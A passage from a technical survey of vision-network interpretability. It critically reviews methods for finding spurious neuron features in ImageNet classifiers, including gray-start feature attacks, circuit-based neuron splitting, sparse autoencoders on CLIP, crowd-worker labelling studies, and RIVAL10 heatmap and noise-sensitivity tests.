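$$z_l^{(k)}=g+\operatorname*{argmax}_{\|\delta\|_2\le 30}\;\alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta).$$

They use 200 steps of a gradient method that adjusts its own step size, on a ResNet-50 that is robust to several kinds of small change. The limit of 30 restricts how much the image can change, unlike the limits of 500 and 1,000 in the published feature attacks. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about 20 on the usual 0–255 scale. The same change can turn about 2.4% of the pixels black or white if it is concentrated on them.

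They give two reasons for not using feature attacks. First, raising a single neuron's activation almost without limit can over-activate it, driving it far beyond the values that photographs produce, and the resulting picture may then reveal little about the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Second, a feature attack starts from a photograph that already shows the attribute, so it may only intensify what is there. In their comparisons, the result often looked much like the original photograph. When the starting image is plain gray instead, an object that appears in it, such as a bird feeder, must come from the network.

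Over-activation is a fair criticism of the published settings, but a lower limit would reduce it for any seed image. Which seed is better depends on the purpose of the test. A gray seed is better for testing whether an attribute can raise a class score without the object, because it contains no object.

Starting from gray gives up the feature attack's main advantage for telling apart two attributes in one photograph, because the starting image contains no cougar that could have grown instead of the wires. It also can't show which attribute produced the response in a particular photograph. If a component responds to several attributes, the optimisation may draw only the one that is easiest to produce from gray, whereas attacks on several different photographs might reveal the others. An attribute that matters only in combination with another, such as a collar that affects the response only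 when it is on a dog's neck, may not appear at all. Gray is also very unlike the photographs on which the network was trained, although Neuhaus and colleagues describe it as an unbiased starting point.

Neuhaus and colleagues used the gray-start pictures to choose which components people should inspect. For each class, they made pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network gave the highest probability for that class. A high probability for a picture without the object suggests that the attribute alone can trigger the label. This evidence is not fully independent, because $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is a term in the class score, so raising it tends to raise the probability.

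A machine-learning researcher then looked at each picture together with five training photographs and their heatmaps, and marked the component as spurious only if the picture, the photographs and the heatmaps all pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

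### The hummingbird and the feeder

A list of top neurons can miss an attribute, as it did for the class "hummingbird". About 15% of that class's training photographs show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues computed their components on the same robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, so that only the method differed. The images for the top five neurons were similar, and none revealed the feeder. The top five components covered more varied groups of photographs, including those with feeders. On the network Neuhaus and colleagues used for their main search, the gray-start picture for the feeder component showed a feeder and no bird. They later found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". They collected such images for many classes in a test set, Spurious ImageNet.

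An average would probably rank an attribute like the feeder too low, since most hummingbird photographs don't include a feeder. But one weakness of the components is that two of them can share an attribute even when their directions are at right angles. In the main search, one component corresponded to whole feeders and another to photographs with part of a feeder.

Applied to all of ImageNet, the neuron method produced 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many as the 322 components. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to their stricter criteria, but the two searches also used different networks and inspected different numbers of candidates, so the totals don't show which method finds more. When they compared the methods on one network, the top neurons of a class shared top photographs much more often than the top components did. For "lumbermill", one of the exceptions,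 the components overlapped heavily and the neurons did not, yet the components picked out tree trunks, a spurious attribute that the top five neurons had missed.

### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

Principal components combine neurons but do not separate the attributes mixed within a single neuron. If a neuron responds to both lipstick and boars, its contribution to a score can still be computed exactly, but no single attribute describes the neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) propose splitting such neurons by circuit, the route through earlier layers by which each attribute reaches them. They assume that the network detects lipstick and boars with different features in earlier layers, and that the two circuits meet only at the shared neuron.

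The method takes the 100 images with the highest peak in neuron $k$'s feature map. For each image, it estimates how much every feature $a$ in the layer below contributed to that peak:

$$R_a=A_a\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_a},$$

where $A_a$ is the strength of the lower feature and the derivative shows how strongly the peak $A_k$ depends on it. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into groups, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

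An older approach clusters the images by all the activations in the neuron's own layer, which also reflect everything else in the picture. For a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, this approach separated images by whether they contained boats or aeroplanes, although neither affected the neuron. The contributions from the layer below include only what affected the neuron, and Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering by them produced cleaner groups in all three ResNets they tested.

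In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons before the class scores looked clearly polysemantic. One responded to printed letters and killer whales, another to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Splitting most neurons brought little benefit, but the boundary between polysemantic neurons and the rest is blurred. Dreyer and colleagues drew five neurons at random and considered three of them polysemantic. One of those three seemed to combine three attributes, so two groups were not enough to separate them.

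The counts also depend on how the similarity between a neuron's images is measured. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, which separated one neuron's images into toy windmills and dogs, giving the neuron two meanings. But the neuron appeared to respond to a single feature, the triangular shapes found in both windmill blades and dogs' ears. The practitioners at Microsoft faced the same uncertainty with zebra patterns and spatulas.

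Later work has instead split each neuron's contribution by the path it takes to the output. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied a version of CLIP whose ResNet ends in several parallel parts called attention heads. Each head takes its own weighted average, rather than a simple average, of the last feature maps. Each neuron therefore contributes to the output through every head, and the output is the sum of the contributions from all neuron-head pairs. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, and its contribution through one head was largest for butterflies on clothing.

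Bu and Gandelsman found that each pair always pushed the output in nearly the same direction. Replacing each pair's contribution with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%. The top images of some pairs still included unrelated things, so a pair with a single output direction may still respond to more than one image attribute. By their measure, many more pairs than neurons were relatively unmixed, but they state that the pairs remain polysemantic.

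### Splitting a whole layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder splits all the neurons of a layer at once, by rewriting the list of values $r$ as a combination of learned directions $d_m$ with strengths $u_m$, most of them zero:

$$r \approx \hat r = d_0+\sum_m u_m d_m.$$

Training reduces the error $r-\hat r$ while keeping the number or total strength of active units low. The usual explanation for why this helps is superposition, the idea that networks store more attributes than they have neurons by giving each one a direction spread over several neurons.

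Attribution carries over with one more term. If the autoencoder replaces the neurons before the class scores, then

$$z_i=\sum_m u_m\,\langle w_i,d_m\rangle+\langle w_i,d_0\rangle+b_i+\langle w_i,\,r-\hat r\rangle.$$

Each unit contributes its strength times the match between its direction and the class weights $w_i$. The final term is the part the autoencoder did not reproduce, which no unit accounts for.

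Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this reduces mixing in CLIP's image encoder. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, as judged by a separate vision network, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. When the autoencoder had as many units as the original layer, about 90% of its units scored better than the original neurons. Scores kept rising up to four times the original width and then fell, and very wide autoencoders scored lower than the narrowest ones.

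Allowing fewer active units per image made the units purer but the reconstruction worse. The autoencoder reproduced 31.3% of the variation in the layer with one active unit, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise, which left about a third of the variation in the error term.

The comparison may understate how focused CLIP's original neurons are. Their values can be negative, and the score rescales each unit's values to run from 0 to 1, so even images that hardly affect a neuron can get a middling weight. This pulls the neuron's score towards the average similarity of all images. Units that are exactly zero for most images avoid this problem. Human judgments give the score some support. Participants who saw the top 16 images of two units agreed with the score 79% of the time about which set was more focused on one thing. Agreement was 93.5% when the two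 scores were far apart, but 55.7%, barely above chance, when they were close.

Autoencoder units also allow a version of the gray start without pixel optimisation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a blank white image to a vision-language model, increases the activation of one unit in its image encoder, and has the language model describe what the image shows. Pach and colleagues tried something similar with 1,000 units and asked for one-word answers. The average similarity between the word and the unit's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of image and class name scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. A one-word label can hide a second attribute that the unit responds to, as can a short list of top images.

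Later results suggest that ordinary autoencoders still leave many attributes mixed together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on a ResNet-18, giving more weight to reproducing the neurons that were already consistent, and obtained noticeably more consistent units than the usual training produces. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, argue that pooling the outputs of all attention heads before training mixes attributes that the network had kept apart, so they learn a separate set of units for each head.

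Their work also exposes a problem with scores based on visual similarity. Some of the units they found responded to written text, so their top images had nothing in common except similar lettering. CLIP rated these images as dissimilar, although the unit arguably had a single attribute. Liu and colleagues used this low similarity to help find the heads that respond to text, but using such a score to count polysemantic units would repeat the mistake made with the triangular shapes. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither a separate vision network nor labelled concepts. Researchers have not yet settled on one measure, so it is hard to say how much mixing remains.

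For attribution, it matters which units are mixed. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the units that contributed most to the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active units typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation for an input, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. An average over all units can therefore look good even when the units that contribute most to an explanation are the least clear. They tested only language models, so it is not known whether autoencoders for vision networks have the same weakness.

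## What people read from heatmaps and feature attacks

Calculating a neuron's contribution to a score takes only arithmetic, but a name like "buckle" or "water" comes from a person who has looked at pictures of what excites the neuron. Researchers have asked crowd workers and engineers to name thousands of neurons this way. Most of these studies recorded what people thought of the pictures, or whether they agreed with each other. Only a few tested whether people could predict how the neuron would respond to a new image.

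### What crowd workers found useful

Singla and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by the robust network's error rate and took 20 classes from the top, 20 from the middle and 20 from the bottom. They did this twice, grouping the photographs once by correct label and once by predicted label, and chose ten neurons for each of the 120 groups. Each of the resulting 1,200 visualisations had three sections: the photographs that excited the neuron most, their heatmaps, and the feature attacks. They recruited 312 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, to assess the visualisations. Five workers assessed each one, except for 29 that got only four assessments, giving 5,971 assessments in total.

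The workers described the neuron in up to three words and again in up to 15. They also rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were, and for more than 800 of the visualisations both average ratings were above 3. Their answers about which section had been most useful were:

| Most useful | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 43.18% |
| Feature attacks | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
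| None | 7% |

People therefore credited the heatmaps in about three quarters of their answers and the feature attacks in half. A majority answered "none" for only 11 of the visualisations (0.92%).

These are preferences, and the workers had no way to find out whether a picture had misled them. Someone who concludes from a heatmap that a neuron responds to fish will call the heatmap useful even if the neuron responds to anything red. The answers also leave out the plain photographs, so a worker might have answered "none" either because the photographs alone were enough to understand the neuron or because they understood nothing.

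The published examples with the most votes for the feature attack came from the classes goldfinch, Afghan hound, monarch butterfly and zebra, all animals with a striking colour, coat or pattern. Perhaps the attack helps most when the heatmap already highlights the animal and the viewer wants to know which aspect of its surface matters, but four examples are too few to tell.

### How well the descriptions agreed

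To compare descriptions that used different words, Singla and colleagues turned each word into a vector with Word2Vec, a program that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. They averaged the vectors of all the words in a description, leaving out common words such as "the". With $u_a$ for the average vector of worker $a$'s description and $n$ workers, the agreement was the mean cosine similarity over all pairs:

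$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{u_a\cdot u_b}{\|u_a\|\,\|u_b\|}.$$

Neuron 1933, shown for the class "greenhouse", was one of the examples workers found easy. They described it as "plant" (twice), "colorful flowers", "leafy greens" and "bunch of plants". Agreement was 0.41 for the short descriptions and 0.54 for the long ones. Neuron 691, shown for "white shark", was one of the difficult examples. Its short descriptions included "structure", "high contrast lines", "Psychedelic colors" and "triangle". Agreement was 0.16 for the short descriptions and 0.34 for the long ones.

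The other examples do not follow this pattern. The appendix lists five easy neurons and five difficult ones, and agreement between the long descriptions averages 0.42 in both groups. For the short descriptions, it averages 0.24 for the easy neurons and 0.21 for the difficult ones. For one of the easy neurons, shown for "scuba diver", agreement between the short descriptions was exactly 0. They included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Each worker apparently found something easy to describe, but they described different things.

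Agreement was higher for longer descriptions, and part of that may come from the averaging. Suppose every word vector is the sum of a component shared by all words, with squared length 0.1, and an unrelated component with squared length 0.9. Two descriptions of $m$ unrelated words each then have a similarity of about

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/m},$$

which is 0.18 for two words and 0.50 for nine. Comparing descriptions of different neurons would have shown how much agreement to expect by chance, but the published scores come without such a baseline.

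High agreement would not settle the matter either, because all five workers can make the same wrong guess.

### What engineers did with the pictures

The 14 practitioners at Microsoft had a more realistic task. Singla and colleagues asked them to imagine that their team was about to deploy the robust ResNet-50 and needed to know where it failed. In a one-hour session, each person inspected two groups of photographs, each with a small decision tree showing which neurons were associated with errors. Ten of the 14 could describe the neurons in both groups. The other four, who struggled with problems such as the mixture of sky and wires, could describe them in only one.

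This amounts to 24 successes in 28 attempts, but the first group was meant to be easy. It came from a set of five whose most important neurons the crowd workers had rated easy to describe, while the second was chosen at random from all 120. If all four failures were in the random groups, the success rate there was 10 in 14. An attempt counted as a success if it produced a description, and nobody then tested the descriptions.

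The practitioners noticed some things worth following up. One thought that a neuron used for "seat belt" was a hair detector. Another suspected that the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. A third, looking at tiger cats, proposed checking whether most of the training photographs had a green background and adding more varied ones if so. Singla and colleagues had also named a tiger-cat neuron "green background", so they and the practitioner interpreted the pictures the same way. Counting the backgrounds in the training photographs would be more useful than this agreement, because the count could prove the suspicion wrong.

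### Core or spurious

For their dataset, Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi asked workers a simpler question, whether a neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. They chose their 232 classes because a standard or a robust ResNet-50 was especially accurate or inaccurate on them. For each of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron, five workers saw the neuron's top five photographs with heatmaps and feature attacks, beside a definition of the class and three more photographs of it. Singla and Feizi labelled a pair spurious if most of the five chose a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 pairs.

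A worker can tell that a neuron focuses on the main object without knowing which attribute it responds to. All five workers placed neuron 957 on the main object for "ruffed grouse", but two wrote that it focused on feathers, one wrote that it focused on the wing, one wrote only "bird", and one noted that all the red parts were inside the object. Any of these answers makes the neuron core, so the label doesn't depend on which attribute is correct. The attribute matters more when the red area covers both an animal and its surroundings, as with the cougar and the wires.

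The labels also depend on the definition of "spurious" given to workers. In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing what the object was. Workers called limbs spurious for "dog" because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked whether the attribute was part of the object. By that rule, a limb is core even if a classifier relies on it far too much.

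### All 1,000 classes

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) applied the same procedure to the other 768 classes. Across both rounds, workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs core and 630 spurious. For 15 classes, they judged all five neurons spurious.

The new consistency check was harder to pass than Singla and Feizi's, in which workers had found the same attribute across 65 photographs for 95% of the spurious neurons. It covered the top 260 photographs of a class, and workers saw 15 heatmaps in three panels. They judged whether any heatmap differed from the others in its panel and whether the three panels showed the same attribute. The pass rate was 95.26% for all pairs, 96.48% for core neurons and 86.83% for spurious ones. The lower rate matters because the spurious neurons are the ones an engineer would want to act on. Spurious neurons may fail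 more often because an object appears in nearly every photograph of its class, while its typical surroundings do not. Far enough down the ranking, those surroundings are missing and the heatmap has to highlight something else, since rescaling gives almost every heatmap a red area.

A narrow majority decided some labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows five workers' answers for neuron 389 and the class "Alpine ibex". Two workers thought the neuron focused on the ibex, and one of them mentioned the leg and head. Two others wrote that it focused on the mountain, and the fifth chose the background without naming anything in it. The neuron was labeled spurious by three votes to two, although all five workers could see the feature attacks.

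Errors in a vote like this affect the rarer label more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among Mechanical Turk workers on an easier task, marking photographs that contained a clearly defined thing such as a lizard. If five workers made independent errors at that rate, the majority would be wrong in 1.8% of cases. Over 5,000 pairs, that would put about 80 core neurons among the 630 labelled spurious. The true number could be higher or lower, because several workers probably misjudge the same ambiguous pictures and hardly any misjudge the clear ones.

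### Ranking photographs by their spurious attributes

Moayeri and colleagues used the labels to sort the photographs of each class by how strongly they show its spurious attributes. Let $S(c)$ be the neurons that are spurious for class $c$, and $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$ over the class. The spuriosity of photograph $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{j\in S(c)}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}}.$$

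If a class has two spurious neurons, and a photograph is two standard deviations above the mean on one and one standard deviation below it on the other, its spuriosity is the average, 0.5. Photographs of otters in water rank near the top of their class for spuriosity, and photographs of otters on land rank near the bottom.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared the accuracy of 89 classifiers on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each of the 357 classes with a spurious neuron. All 89 did worse on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The gaps varied much more between classes than between classifiers, and the classifiers tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. The researchers concluded that the training data matters more for these biases than the type of network or the way it is trained. But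 every classifier was tested on the same 20 photographs per class, so a few photographs that are hard for any classifier would also make the gaps look alike.

In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower for the high-ranked photographs. For "car wheel" it was 54.2 percentage points lower, because these photographs show most of a car and the classifiers identify them as cars. Some photographs of this kind arguably have the wrong label.

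The ranking can also help repair a classifier. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five classifiers on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs of each class. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs from the same classes did not close the gap.

The formula uses only the neurons' values and the labels core and spurious, not the neurons' names, so a neuron called "water" that in fact responds to ripples would give the same ranking. The accuracy gap is evidence that the sorted photographs differ in something that affects classifiers' accuracy, but a person still has to work out what it is.

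A neuron's lowest-ranked photographs can help identify an attribute that its heatmaps don't show. On a dataset of faces labelled by blond or brown hair, Moayeri and colleagues found neurons whose heatmaps covered the face instead of the hair. Within each class, the people in the top photographs appeared to be of the same race, and the bottom photographs showed the opposite. Singla and Feizi had warned that neither heatmaps nor feature attacks can display this kind of attribute. The crowd workers who labelled Salient ImageNet never saw a neuron's lowest-ranked photographs.

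### Did the feature attack add anything?

A researcher could measure what feature attacks add by showing one group of people the photographs and heatmaps, showing another group the same pictures plus the feature attacks, and testing both groups on new images. Neither Singla and colleagues nor Singla and Feizi did this. Their workers saw all three sections at once, so a correct description could have come from any of them.

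Salient ImageNet relied mainly on heatmaps by design, since workers needed the feature attacks only when the red region covered several objects. In the workers' written reasons for their answers, Singla and Feizi counted more than 1,200 uses of "highlighted", their word for the heatmaps, and 29 of "amplified", their word for the feature attacks. Part of that difference comes from workers repeating the question, which contained the phrase "Highlighted visual attributes". Still, the labels are mostly evidence about what people read from heatmaps, and the consistency checks used no feature attacks.

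These studies also did not test whether people understand robust networks better than standard ones. Singla and colleagues compared visualisations from both kinds of network for five classes and judged those from the robust network much easier to interpret. They recommended that others test this with people.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment closer to what is needed, although it used feature visualisations instead of feature attacks. The 174 participants saw optimised images for a unit, then chose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would excite the unit more. The method used to make the optimised images affected how often they chose correctly, so this design can measure how useful one kind of picture is. It also suits ambiguous neurons, because covering the cougar in one copy and the wires in the other would force participants to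 choose between them. But the units were class scores, for which recognising the object may be enough, and a square patch can't cover a cougar's colour and leave its texture visible.

### Testing whether people can predict the neuron

Prediction tests can mislead too. In the task that Borowski and colleagues introduced, participants see images that excite a unit strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new images excites it more. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could apparently rule out one of the new images because it resembled the weakly exciting ones. An earlier study had scored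 the ResNet at 83% and the transformer at 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead.

Colin and colleagues therefore removed the choice between two images. They studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers, and showed each participant an optimised image, nine top photographs and their heatmaps. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Let $p$ be the share of pixels in that photograph's heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

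$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the mean is at the 70th percentile and the click lands at the 94th, the score is 0.9. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5 whether the heatmap is concentrated or spread out. Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The click scores below are multiplied by 100.

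| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (trained on labels) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (trained on labels) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least. This is a good reason to distrust the ease and confidence ratings from the older crowd study. Agreement between descriptions is more reliable, since it correlated with the click scores (0.82), though only across six networks and not from one feature to the next. Clicks were more accurate for networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas.

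A click tests whether a participant can tell where a feature responds, but not what it responds to there. A participant who thinks a feature responds to a dog's eyes will click on the head and score well even if the feature responds to the fur. This study, too, showed all the pictures together.

Checking a description against the neuron's response to many images is a more direct test of what it responds to. Usually, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes, raters see only the images that excite a neuron most, and the score is the share of those images that fit the description. Under that rule "animal" is a perfect description of a neuron that responds only to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues instead had workers mark which photographs contained the described thing, whether or not they excited the neuron. They then computed the correlation

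$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's value for photograph $i$, $c_i$ records whether the described thing is present, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations. The description "animal" now loses points for every cat and bird that leaves the neuron inactive.

Marking every photograph would have cost about $600 per description. Oikarinen and colleagues cut this to $0.72 by choosing mostly photographs that were likely to affect the result and by allowing for the workers' error rate. They tested descriptions that five computer programs had written for 100 neurons in each of two networks. In one of these, a standard ResNet-50, the neurons came from the layer just before the class scores. The best program's descriptions of them had an average correlation of only 0.18 with the neurons' values, or 0.21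 with help from an image-text model. Worker errors lower such correlations, and a yes-or-no description can't match every change in a neuron's value. But a version of the test without human raters gave the same program only 0.24.

The best program was also the only one of the five designed to explain a neuron's whole range of values. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the others did worse partly because they focused on the highest values and so produced descriptions that were too specific. People who read heatmaps and feature attacks made from a neuron's top five or six photographs may well make the same mistake, but nobody in these studies scored their descriptions this way.

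## Checking neurons against known image attributes

When people describe a neuron as "floppy ears", a researcher can test the description on photographs in which someone has outlined the floppy ears. Comparing the neuron's heatmap with the outline shows whether the neuron responds in the right place. Adding noise inside the outline shows whether the classifier relies on that region. A researcher can also collect photographs that show an attribute without the object it usually accompanies, and check whether the classifier still predicts the object. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others, since a neuron can respond in the right place and still have little weight for any class.

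### Heatmaps and outlined attributes

RIVAL10 is a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined attributes, described by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*. They took the photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and merged the classes into ten broad ones, such as dog, bird, ship and truck. Crowd workers marked which of 18 attributes each photograph showed, including floppy ears, horns, wheels and text, and then outlined each one they had marked. The dataset also includes an outline of the whole object.

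To match neurons to attributes, Moayeri and colleagues start with a robust ResNet-50 and one class, such as dog. For each neuron, they take the ten training photographs of dogs that activate it most and make a Grad-CAM map for each photograph, which for these neurons is the ordinary heatmap. They keep the pixels with at least half the map's maximum value and compute the IoU (shared area divided by combined area) between these pixels and the attribute's outlined area. The neuron with the highest average IoU over its ten photographs becomes the candidate for that attribute. They then repeat the measurement on all test photographs that show a dog with the attribute.

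For floppy ears, the search picked neuron 1448, with an average IoU of 0.50. Moayeri and colleagues consider this promising evidence that a match found on ten photographs holds for other photographs.

An IoU of 0.50 is far above chance. If the ears cover a tenth of the photograph and the heatmap highlights a random tenth, the expected overlap is about 1% of the image and the IoU is about 0.05. For comparison, the workers averaged an IoU of 0.745 when they outlined attributes that already had reference outlines.

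But a neuron that responds to something else can score just as well. Suppose a dog's head covers 1,600 pixels, of which 1,000 belong to its ears. A neuron that responds to heads, with a heatmap that covers exactly the head, scores

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}600}=0.625$$

against the ear outline, which is higher than neuron 1448. A true ear neuron can do worse. If its heatmap highlights 1,000 pixels, but only 600 of them lie on the ears because the map is slightly misplaced, its IoU is 600/1,400, or about 0.43. Comparing each heatmap with the outlines of several attributes and of the whole object would help, but RIVAL10 has no outline for heads.

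The coarse grid also lowers the scores of small attributes. If a single cell of the 7 by 7 grid is active, enlarging the map and keeping everything above half the maximum leaves a patch of about 630 pixels, or more at the edge of the image. If the outline of a dog's eye contains 200 pixels, a neuron that responds only to the eye can score at most 0.32. Scores for eyes and ears are therefore not comparable, and a low score for a small attribute is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to it.

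#### Picking the best of 2,048 neurons

A search for the best match always returns a neuron, even if no neuron responds to the attribute. That neuron's measured score also tends to be higher than its true average. Suppose every neuron's true average IoU with the ears is 0.20, and averages over ten photographs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 2,048 independent scores would then typically be about 0.37, which is about 3.4 standard deviations above the true average.

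Testing the winner on new photographs is the most valuable part of the procedure because it corrects for this kind of luck. It doesn't correct for a confusion that persists in new photographs. For example, a neuron for heads highlights the head in the test photographs too, so its score stays high.

The test photographs all show dogs with floppy ears, so the score also can't show whether a neuron responds equally to pointed ears. RIVAL10 labels "ears" and "floppy ears" separately, so a researcher could check for this by comparing the neuron's values for dogs with floppy ears and dogs with other ears, without using a heatmap. For "hairy", "wet" and "metallic", comparing values is more informative than comparing outlines, since the outline of a dog's hair is nearly the same as the outline of the dog.

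The matching procedure scores Grad-CAM maps but not feature attacks. The outlines could be used to score an attack in a similar way, for example by the share of the total pixel change that falls on the ears. This score could distinguish an ear neuron from a paw neuron, but it would only measure where the image changed. An attack that turned the ears red would score as well as one that made them longer, although the two changes suggest that the neuron responds to different attributes.

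### Adding noise to part of a photograph

A heatmap for a class score shows where the evidence is, but not how much worse the classifier would do without it. Moayeri and colleagues measured this directly by adding random noise either to the object or to everything else in the image. They used seven noise levels and ten trials per level, for a total of about 350,000 trials per network. Before these tests, each network was given a new last layer, and only that layer was trained on the ten RIVAL10 classes. All the networks were at least 90% accurate on clean photographs.

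Some networks tolerate noise anywhere better than others, so the raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare. With $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy when the noise is in the background, $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy when it is on the object, and $\bar a$ for the average of the two, they defined the relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. If accuracy is 80% with noise in the background and 60% with noise on the object, the average is 70% and the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A negative value would mean that noise in the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object.

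The networks differed greatly on this measure. Robust ResNets had the lowest values, well below those of standard ResNets. Vision transformers relied relatively more on the object as the noise increased, while ResNets hardly changed. Yet Moayeri and colleagues found that the average IoU between the Grad-CAM maps and the object's outline was similar for all the networks. From the maps alone, the networks would have seemed to use backgrounds to about the same extent.

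The result for robust networks is a problem for feature attacks, which need a robust network to produce readable pictures. If robust networks depend more on backgrounds than standard ones do, some of their most important neurons may respond to spurious attributes that matter less to standard networks. A second test also suggests that robust networks depend heavily on backgrounds. Replacing the background with plain grey reduced accuracy most for robust ResNets and for networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

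There were also large differences between classes, which a single average for a whole network doesn't show. Many photographs of ships were harder to classify with noise in the background than with noise on the ship. Li's 2026 experiments with pasted objects confirm that classes differ, with accuracy depending heavily on the background for airplanes but hardly at all for dogs.

#### When the mask is itself a heatmap

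Outlining attributes by hand is too expensive for all of ImageNet. For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi used neuron heatmaps as masks instead. Once workers had judged a neuron core or spurious for a class, its rescaled feature map $m$ set the strength of the noise at each pixel of the photograph $x$:

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m).$$

Here $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, $\sigma$ sets the overall noise level, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. At $\sigma=0.25$, a pixel where the mask is 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range, and a pixel where the mask is 0 doesn't change. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to blacking out the region because the networks had never trained on photographs with black patches, so the patch itself might have caused a drop in accuracy.

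For the class "drake", noise in any spurious region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 36 percentage points more than noise in any core region. Of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, 34, including "drake", had some spurious region where noise lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than it did in some core region. This compares the most harmful spurious region with the least harmful core region in each class, so it doesn't mean that the network relied mainly on spurious attributes in all 34.

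To compare whole classes, Singla and Feizi merged the core masks of each photograph by taking the highest value at each pixel, and did the same with the spurious masks. They tested four standard networks: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 and two sizes of EfficientNet. At every noise level, noise in the core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise in the spurious regions. They concluded that none of the four networks distinguished much between core and spurious regions.

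Imprecise masks could produce the same result. Suppose that noise confined to the bird would lower accuracy by 40 points and noise confined to the water by 10. If each mask puts only 70% of its noise in the right place and the rest in the other region, and the effects simply add up, the measured drops are

$$0.7\times40+0.3\times10=31\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times40+0.7\times10=19.$$

A gap of 30 points shrinks to 12. Masks made from a 7 by 7 grid are almost certain to be somewhat misplaced, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover all of its attribute.

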